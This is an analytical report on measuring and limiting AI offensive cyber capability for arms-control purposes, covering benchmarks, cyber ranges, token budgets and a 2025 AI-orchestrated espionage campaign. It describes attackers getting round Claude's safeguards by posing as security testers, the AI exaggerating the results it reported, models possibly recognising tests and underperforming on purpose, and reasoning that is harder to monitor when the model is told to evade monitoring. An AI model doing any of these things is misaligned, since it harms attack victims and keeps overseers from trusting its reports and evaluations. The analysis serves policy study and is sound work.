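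To restrict a capability, a treaty limit on training has to take effect before open-weight models catch up with closed ones, because it has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded. A limit that allows today's best closed models also allows open-weight equivalents about half a year later.

### A trigger for inspection

Compute could still help decide which models deserve a closer look. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends it as a "primary trigger", partly because tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes compute as most useful as a first filter, after which regulators would evaluate the model itself.

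Training compute can be a much cruder measure when it only triggers an inspection, because it does not have to rank the models above the threshold or get the ratios between them right. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the only loss is an unnecessary inspection. It is more serious if a dangerous model stays below the threshold, because nobody will inspect it. Assuming 30 trillion training tokens, this would happen with the 27-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained, which would use about half the compute that triggers the EU's rules, both before and after it learned to exploit software.

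Regulators would have to revise a trigger regularly to keep such cases rare. To catch models as capable as those that take 10^25 FLOP to train today, they would have to lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^24 after a year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two, if training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year. Export officials, by contrast, had to keep raising their limits on computers. Because AI chips are also getting faster, a falling threshold would cover more developers every year, and inspectors would have more work. The European Commission can update its threshold without a new vote on the whole law. Under the draft treaty, the technical body's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

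Some models would need inspection regardless of training compute. An agreement could require it whenever a developer trains a capable model on attack tasks or plans to publish a capable model's weights. Inspection of open-weight models must come before release, because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. A duty to report specialised training would be hard to enforce against a team of seven with 16 chips, but larger companies and government laboratories would find it harder to ignore.

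Inspectors would also have to be sure they were testing the right model, because a state could present a weakened version and withhold the real one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside protected hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, and checking that the weights match those the developer trained or uses. They doubt that current chips are secure enough to resist a determined government.

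Finally, the parties would have to agree on what result counts as dangerous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a minimum threshold for cyber capability based on a model's expected harm, but acknowledges important uncertainties in the numbers. Expected harm depends on who can use the model and which systems they attack, so the inspectors would need a test whose results still hold when the target changes.

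## Do benchmarks and cyber ranges give a rating that holds across targets?

The direct way to measure how well a model attacks is to have it attack a target and score the result, as developers and government testers already do for many major models. These scores reflect attacking ability more closely than training compute does, but the people who build each test choose its target.

### What the tests score

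Many tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which isolate single skills such as breaking a cipher or taking apart a compiled program. Cybench, a well-known set, has 40 of them from human competitions. The first human team to solve each one took between two minutes and about 25 hours, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. Before April 2025 no model could solve any of the AI Security Institute's expert-level exercises. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

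Other tests start from a flaw in real software and differ in how far the model must take the attack. Yan describes stages that run from triggering the flaw, through running unauthorised code, to achieving an attacker's goal such as stealing data. Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model that scored 63 per cent on CyberGym, which only requires the model to reproduce the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42 per cent on ExploitGym, which requires a working exploit. If an agreement rated models by percentage alone, the small model would rank above Astra even though its test required less.

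### How long a task can a model complete?

A time horizon looks more like a nuclear yield, because it has a unit and no built-in maximum. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes, meaning that the model is estimated to succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a human expert that long.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80 per cent horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. After t months the horizon is then

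H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/4.7)

which makes it about 5.9 times as long after a year. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year. Leaving any one model out of the newer estimate moves it only between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the research group METR's results for general software tasks imply 4.2. The acceleration is therefore probably real, but the estimate did not last. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon beat both trends.

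On the 4.7-month trend, models would take about 26 months to go from 16-minute tasks to 12-hour tasks, the longest in AISI's set. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved every task of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time, so the comparison exaggerates the jump, but hardly by enough to explain it.

Nobody can say how long Mythos Preview's horizon is, because the set has only six tasks of eight hours or more. A model that succeeds at 80 per cent of such tasks would still solve all six with a probability of

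0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

A model with a perfect result could therefore have a horizon of about ten hours or of a hundred. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The earlier *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) combined five sets of tasks, ranging from one-second terminal commands to exercises lasting hours, and estimated many of the human times with help from AI.

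Even with better timing, the horizon would still depend on the target. AISI applies its figure only to tasks similar to those in its own set, and notes that models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly, but easily complete others that humans find hard. A model with a ten-hour horizon may therefore fail at some attacks that would take an expert ten hours.

### Three simulated networks

Cyber ranges resemble a real attack more closely because the model has to find its way through a whole network and recover from its mistakes. AISI has published results for three ranges.

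| Range | Simulated target | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Network with industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
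| Cooling Tower | Same | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger security | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. The later version succeeded twice as often, but ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 37 per cent of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved.

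Mythos Preview's earlier failure on Cooling Tower gave little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck among the office computers. An inspector worried about another Stuxnet might have misread the score as a sign that it could not.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in its earlier ranges. Zero Energy has no planted route and has stronger security controls, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both Astra models formed hypotheses,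 ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both had a 100 per cent success rate, so their results differ only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A perfect record in 12 runs still leaves some doubt about reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would achieve it about one time in 20.

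The test conditions matter more than the small sample. AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public model refuse such work. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A configuration mistake also exposed more internal systems to the models than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but in effect they started with an attacker's foothold in the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. That gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

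To turn 12 out of 12 into a rating, an inspector would have to correct for each of these conditions, much as seismologists corrected for the rock under a test site. AISI plans to measure one correction by running the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. But it cannot say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so results on the two ranges have no common scale. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, is trying to build one. Its *Introducing SOLVE+* extends a system for scoring the difficulty of exploit-writing challenges to whole operations, but the extended system is still at version 0.5.

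### The same two models on other targets

Irregular has also built a test from real mobile devices, databases, online services and networks, with their normal defences in place. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The company sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

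The first six rows below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the rest from the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's score divided by Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 4.5 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.0 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | – |
| CyScenarioBench (attacks with many stages) | 27% | 59% | 2.2 |
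| Evading detection | 51% | 52% | 1.0 |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.4 |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 1.3 |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | 7.1 |

Irregular's predictions of difficulty did not hold up well. Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. Chance could explain that reversal, because with 60 challenges in each group, a gap of nine points would be only about one standard error. But Sol did slightly worse on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, when it should have done much better. If specialists who build such tests cannot reliably order their targets by difficulty, negotiators would struggle to agree on a representative set.

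The last column is a bigger problem for a rating. Depending on the target, Astra ranges from no better than Sol to seven times as good. Part of this spread comes from using percentages, which leave a model that already scores 78.5 little room to improve. Comparing the odds of success instead does not help much, because Astra's odds are about ten times Sol's on the easy challenges, 2.4 times on the medium ones, and almost equal at evading detection. Evasion is also the skill that a network without security staff tests least, so Zero Energy could show a huge advance even if evasion had not improved.

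The drop from 100 to 39 per cent between OpenAI's two ExploitBench results is easy to misread. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had already seen the older flaws in training, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 component.

Contamination may explain some of the drop, but OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow the kind of attack the test requires. If five do not, Astra's 39 per cent becomes 52 per cent of the remaining 15. Unsuitable flaws would explain the whole drop only if there were about 12 of them. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit.

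Sol's 5.5 per cent partly reflects a limit of 300 turns per attempt. It scored 11.5 per cent when it ran into fewer limits, which would cut Astra's lead from sevenfold to about threefold. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the same test. These may matter more than its 39 per cent to anyone worried about attacks, but the score doesn't count them because it covers only assigned flaws.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

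In September 2026 Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, launched the most explicit attempt so far at a quasi-yield metric for AI. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) gives each of 18 models a single number, the Cyber Weapon Index (CWI):

CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

The Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) measures how well a model finds flaws in two compiled programs without seeing their source code. One is small and has a planted flaw, and the other is a large software component of a widely used kind and has a real flaw. The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far the model gets in taking over a Windows network, with and without a stolen password. Booz Allen checks the network's logs instead of relying on the model's report of what it did, which is a strength.

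The formula gives both scores equal weight, but no single weighting suits every target. A model needs little vulnerability research to break into a network where staff reuse weak passwords, but it may need a great deal to break into a fully patched network. The table shows the index recalculated with other weights.

| Model | VRS | KCAS | Index with 25% VRS | Published index (50%) | Index with 75% VRS |
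|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 83 | 80 | 77 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 47 | 38 | 29 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 43 | 36 | 29 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 29 | 36 | 34 | 33 | 31 |

Claude Mythos comes first with any of these weights, and Grok-4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stay second and third. The order below them changes with the weights. Meta's Muse Spark and the Chinese model Kimi K3 tie in the published index, although Muse Spark sometimes took over the whole network and Kimi K3 never did. Muse Spark leads by nine points if vulnerability research counts for a quarter of the index, but Kimi K3 leads by nine if vulnerability research counts for three quarters.

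The vulnerability score also depends heavily on which two programs were chosen. Booz Allen found that models of every kind scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, while nine leading models scored zero on the real one. Only Claude Mythos understood the real flaw well enough to exploit it. With a different program, other models might have succeeded or all of them might have failed. Eight of the 18 models also have a published vulnerability score of zero, which is hard to reconcile with the near-maximum scores reported for the planted flaw.

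In the October update, Booz Allen (2026) marks models that refused to attack without special permission from their developers. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused because Booz Allen did not have privileged accounts for them. Their scores therefore depend partly on the testers' access, and someone who got round the safeguards could do more with these models than the index suggests. The harness also matters, as Booz Allen found that the much lower-rated Claude Sonnet rivalled Mythos when it had a good one.

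Adrian Sanabria, who writes a newsletter for network defenders, likes the index's simplicity and thinks its Windows network resembles those of many real victims. His main objection, in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), is that the index leaves out what an attack costs. He also assumes that nobody was trying to stop the models. Booz Allen describes the network as defended and equipped with intrusion sensors, but having sensors doesn't mean that staff were responding to them.

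Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the results. It announced the index together with Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against AI attackers, and its report urges the United States to speed up AI for both attack and defence. That interest is a reason to be wary of the word "weapon" and of the forecast that most models would be able to complete a full attack within six months, but not to dismiss the measurements.

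The results used to sell the product also weaken the case for the index. In Booz Allen's own tests, defences designed to deceive AI attackers cut the attackers' success by more than 95 per cent. An unchanged model that had always succeeded against the original network would succeed less than one time in 20 once these defences were added.

### Thresholds that name the target

OpenAI does not reduce cyber capability to one number when it decides what safeguards a model needs. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds, of which "Critical" is the highest. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it in cybersecurity:

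- The model can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.
- Given only a high-level goal, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

This approach is more honest than a target-free score because it specifies the kind of target the model has to beat. It also has practical consequences. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met that level and had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards.

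But "many", "hardened" and "critical" have no agreed measure. OpenAI based its decision partly on expert-led tests in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating too. Yet Irregular tested the same model and found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In the browser exploit Irregular describes, the testers had turned off the sandbox, the barrier that contains a compromised web page.

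These findings may be compatible. OpenAI's experts may have gotten better performance from the model, and "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than "hardened". A company can tolerate such differences because it only has to decide when to add its own safeguards. Two rival governments would have to resolve them before they could agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Whether a model meets the threshold also depends on the targets. If software makers used Astra to find and fix every flaw that it could exploit, the same model might no longer meet the first condition. This makes sense for a measure of danger, but it would be awkward in a treaty because the model's legal status could change as software changed.

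### A floor where a limit needs a ceiling

Scores are better at ranking models that are far apart than at measuring the distance between them. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every test in the table above, and it solved Zero Energy while Sol failed. Officials can act on that ranking without an exact ratio. On the day AISI published its results, the UK's cyber agency, the NCSC, issued a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

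A benchmark can no longer even rank the best models once they reach the top of its scale. AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer than one round of tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a statement in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months". David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells tests of this kind, so he has a commercial interest in dismissing the public ones, but the perfect scores on ExploitBench and Zero Energy support his claim.

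Testers can keep building harder targets, but a limit based on one test would not carry over to the next. They can also keep a test secret so that developers cannot train on it. US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing leading models. Secrecy should reduce contamination, but a rival government cannot check a score on a test it is not allowed to see.

A more basic difficulty is that a score can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", and says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A limit on capability needs an upper bound, but even ten failures in ten honest attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 26 per cent, which is enough for an attacker who can try again.

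A government that wanted a low rating could also train its model to fail on anything that looks like a test, then restore its full ability afterwards. The model might even recognise a test and underperform without being told to, a possibility OpenAI discusses in the GPT-6 Astra system card. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. But OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's when testers asked Astra to evade monitoring, although Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. Inspectors would therefore need the developer's help to remove safeguards and get the model's best performance, and the developer of a model near the limit would have a strong reason to refuse.

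Even if inspectors solved all of this and could measure exactly how often a model takes over a given network, they would still not know how much damage the model could do. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) refers to a "current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity" in general. These tests do not fill that gap, because most of them stop when the attacker gains control. On such a test, taking over Merck's network would earn the same score as taking over WPP's, although NotPetya cost Merck far more.

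## How do inference budgets and parallel copies change the scale of an attack?

A test score describes what a model achieves in one attempt on a fixed budget. An attacker chooses the budget, the number of copies and the networks to attack after the developer has trained the model and inspectors have tested it, so a model with a single rating could carry out one break-in or ten thousand.

### One long attempt or many short ones

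An attacker with a budget of 50 million tokens can give them all to one agent, which then has enough to explore a network, notice a mistake and look for another way in. The attacker can also start ten agents with five million tokens each and hope that one succeeds. Researchers call the single long attempt serial and the simultaneous attempts parallel.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI to compare one long attempt with several short ones at the same total budget. Ten short attempts count as a success if any one succeeds.

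| Test | Total tokens | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 5 million | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 63% | 65% |

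None of these benchmarks is a cyber test. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are the most like an attack, because the agent works inside a computer system and builds on its earlier steps. Splitting the budget among several attempts helped only a little on these two. On TerminalBench, ten attempts overtook one only when they had at least five million tokens to share. With less, each agent ran out of tokens before it made useful progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse than with a single attempt. In a long attack, one capable agent with the whole budget may therefore do better than several copies sharing it.

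Parallel attempts also help only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. Checking the answer to a medical question may take a doctor, but an attacker can check an exploit by running it. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, considers this one of the attackers' main advantages. Defenders often get no clear sign of success, and a mistake can take down the network they are protecting.

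### What more tokens buy

For cyber tasks, the main evidence on longer attempts is AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study that covers 78 capture-the-flag exercises and 11 models. For each exercise, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared that number with the time a skilled human would need. It did the same for 211 software tasks from METR. In both sets the relationship was roughly a power law:

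tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens, although individual tasks vary a lot. AISI gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures must be rough, because the power law allows at most a 60-fold increase from a one-minute task to a one-hour task.

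A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. About 8 per cent of the cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour cyber range, with fewer than 30 million. On a similar set of 71 exercises, McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to measure their limits.

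The budget also changes a model's 80 per cent time horizon.

| | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Horizon at 50 million tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6 times |
| The best models | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7 times |

Using 20 times as many tokens made the horizon seven times as long. The power law would predict an increase of at least 20 times if models failed only because they ran out of tokens. But some failures have causes that more tokens do not fix. The law also describes the fewest tokens with which any model succeeded, while the horizon requires success four times out of five. The 14-hour figure may also be an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's earlier horizon study took 12 hours.

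Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, warn against treating equal multiples of human time as equal steps in difficulty. They reanalysed METR's software tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily after that. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, both increases in the table are substantial, because they start above 30 minutes.

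The measured speed of progress depends on the token budget too. AISI's estimate that time horizons double every 4.7 months came from tests with 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens. Applied to AISI's estimate, that would mean doubling about every 2.9 months, or 17-fold growth in a year instead of sixfold. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens, though they do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks. If an agreement limited time horizons without fixing the token budget, two honest inspectors could disagree about both a model's time horizon and how fast models were improving.

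Long attempts are cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million.

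The same 50 million tokens would cover 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 72 per cent of the time, far more often than the single long attempt. This advantage depends on what the 5 per cent measures.

### The arithmetic of copies

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

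P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. On this arithmetic, anyone who could pay for enough copies could turn a weak model into a reliable weapon.

But an average of 5 per cent can hide large differences between targets. Suppose the model cannot breach half of them at all, and each attempt on the others succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The average for a single attempt is still 5 per cent. After n attempts on every target, the share breached is

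0.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)

| Attempts on each target | Share breached if every target has a 5% chance | Share breached if half are immune and half have a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 25 | 72% | 46% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

A tester who attacks each target once gets 5 per cent in both cases and cannot tell them apart. The tester has to attack the same targets repeatedly to learn how many are immune, and extra copies never breach the immune ones.

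A target may be immune because its owner has fixed every flaw the model can find, or because the attacker cannot reach it. Copies of one model share the same knowledge, so if one overlooks a flaw, the others may too. But a target may be immune only to short attempts. On The Last Ones, 30 copies with a million tokens each would probably all have failed, while one copy with 30 million had a chance. A better model or a new zero-day can also make an immune target vulnerable.

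On a live network, failed attempts can make later ones harder. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. However long the attacker continues, the overall chance of success is only

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 33%

Copies that run at the same time might finish before defenders react, but a sudden burst of activity is also easier to notice. AISI's ranges have had no staff watching for intruders, so the success rates measured there don't account for the risk that a failed attempt alerts defenders and makes the next one harder.

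### Depth and breadth

An attacker can use extra copies to go deeper into one target or to attack more targets. With the same half-immune population and 1,000 attempts to spend, the expected results are:

| Targets | Attempts on each | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 |

A criminal who will take any victim should spread attempts across as many targets as possible. A spy who needs the files of one particular ministry has at best an even chance of success, however many attempts are made, and should stop repeating the same attempt fairly soon. After ten failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds has dropped from 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent, because the failures suggest that the target is immune. The money would be better spent on a longer attempt or a new exploit.

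Irregular has proposed using cost per success for this decision, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, trying each target once costs $200 per break-in. Trying each target up to 50 times, and stopping when an attempt works, costs about $600 per break-in, because most of the money is spent on immune targets. Attacks on real networks may cost more than attacks in exercises, as the median Zero Energy attack did at $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

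The attacker also risks a result far from the expected number. If 1,000 organisations all run the same software with the same settings, they may all be immune or all be vulnerable. One attempt on each would still average 50 break-ins, but the actual result would be either none or about 100. More copies therefore make an attack larger without making its effect much more predictable.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

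In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means three to six, the success rate was about 10 to 20 per cent.

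The group built a harness that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning for services or testing a stolen password, and assigned them to separate copies of Claude. The group worked on several targets at once. Most of its tools were ordinary open-source programs for security testing, and the code it wrote itself mainly connected them to the model. Another Anthropic analysis of misuse concludes that orchestration, the ability to organise agents and tools in this way, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, as technical skill once did.

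Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to exploitation, whether to use stolen passwords on other systems, and which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Those decisions limited how far the campaign could grow. If people must do 10 to 20 per cent of the work, a team of fixed size can handle five to ten times as many targets as it could without AI. Beyond that, extra copies only wait for approval, unless the operators let the agents decide more. The operators also had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

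All these figures come from Anthropic, which can see only how people use its own models and has a commercial interest in how its models and security appear. It inferred the AI's share of the work from the speed, number and pattern of requests. No one has published a comparison with what a human team would have achieved against the same 30 organisations. The campaign does show that the AI models of 2025, which were much weaker than those available now, could run most of an espionage operation.

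### What Britain saw in autumn 2026

If AI copies are cheap to run, attacks should have multiplied. The NCSC, which helps British organisations respond to serious incidents, publishes yearly incident counts. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts for the latest year, and *UK* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025) gives those for the year before.

| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Incidents needing the NCSC's support | Nationally significant incidents |
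|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6 per cent, while nationally significant incidents fell by 61 per cent. That fall calls for caution because The Record reported that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, told a Glasgow conference in 2026 that the rate of incidents had held relatively steady since the previous October. At the earlier rate of 17 a month, the total would have passed 80 in less than five months. The NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents.

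In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, added that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws companies were finding.

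Three weeks later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Chismon et al., 2026) dates the rise from September, just after the year covered by the annual counts. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", which are harnesses designed to test an organisation's defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

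The phrase "marked rise" is imprecise, and attacks that use AI could increase while the total stays level if attackers are simply changing tools. But the NCSC's description fits an attack that relies on trying many targets. The agents work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. They exploit only known weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new technical ability. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, although later versions may not be. The NCSC thinks standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Most owners could therefore make their systems immune to these attacks, and the agents are finding the systems whose owners have not done so.

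### Could an agreement limit inference capacity?

The scale of an AI attack depends on the money, chips and model access the attacker has at the time, whereas a state settles the yield of its warheads and the size of its arsenal before a war begins. An agreement might therefore limit the capacity to run models, or require states to declare it, as a counterpart to the proposed limits on training.

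A rough calculation shows how small an attacker's needs are. At two operations per parameter for each token, an attempt of 50 million tokens with DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, takes

2 × (37 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) = 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP

Under the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 8.5 × 10^19 operations a day, enough for 23 attempts. The treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 such chips unmonitored, and a cluster of 16 could make about 370 attempts a day.

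| Campaign | Attempts | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 targets, 50 attempts on each | 1,500 | 4 days | 2 hours |
| 10,000 targets, one attempt on each | 10,000 | 27 days | 10 hours |
| 1 million targets, one attempt on each | 1 million | 7 years | 6 weeks |

Chips usually run a finished model less efficiently than they train one, so attacks could take ten times as long as estimated. Even then, a hidden cluster could attack 30 organisations in about six weeks. A limit on hardware would mainly slow campaigns against hundreds of thousands of targets.

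Having only 16 H100s would also restrict an attacker's choice of model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, and the 16 chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. The attacker would need a smaller model, such as the 27-billion-parameter one that Li and colleagues trained to exploit software.

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, as they would to enforce a training limit. From the count they could work out how much computing the chips can do, but not what the chips are being used for, and nearly all of them are doing ordinary commercial work. Suppose a company serves 100 million people who each use 10,000 tokens a day, or a trillion tokens a day in total. The campaign against 30 targets, with 50 attempts on each, would use 75 billion tokens, which over a month is 0.25 per cent of the company's traffic. A limit low enough to stop the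 campaign would also shut down the service, and a declaration of the company's token use accurate to within one per cent would not reveal the campaign.

Running parallel copies is harder to control than training a model. Slower connections between groups of chips would hinder a training run but not an attack, because copies attacking different targets barely need to communicate. An attacker could run them in several countries, on rented machines or through many customer accounts.

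To find attacks in the commercial traffic, inspectors would have to read what users send to the models, including companies' and governments' secrets. Even then, they might not be able to tell an attack from an authorised test. In the 2025 campaign, each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security companies testing their clients' defences. Many users who say this are telling the truth. Martin reports that the British government has used AI to search its own live systems in an exercise called Project DROMOS, which found hundreds of potential security problems. An inspector who saw the model's activity would still need to know who owned the network and whether the owner had agreed to the test.

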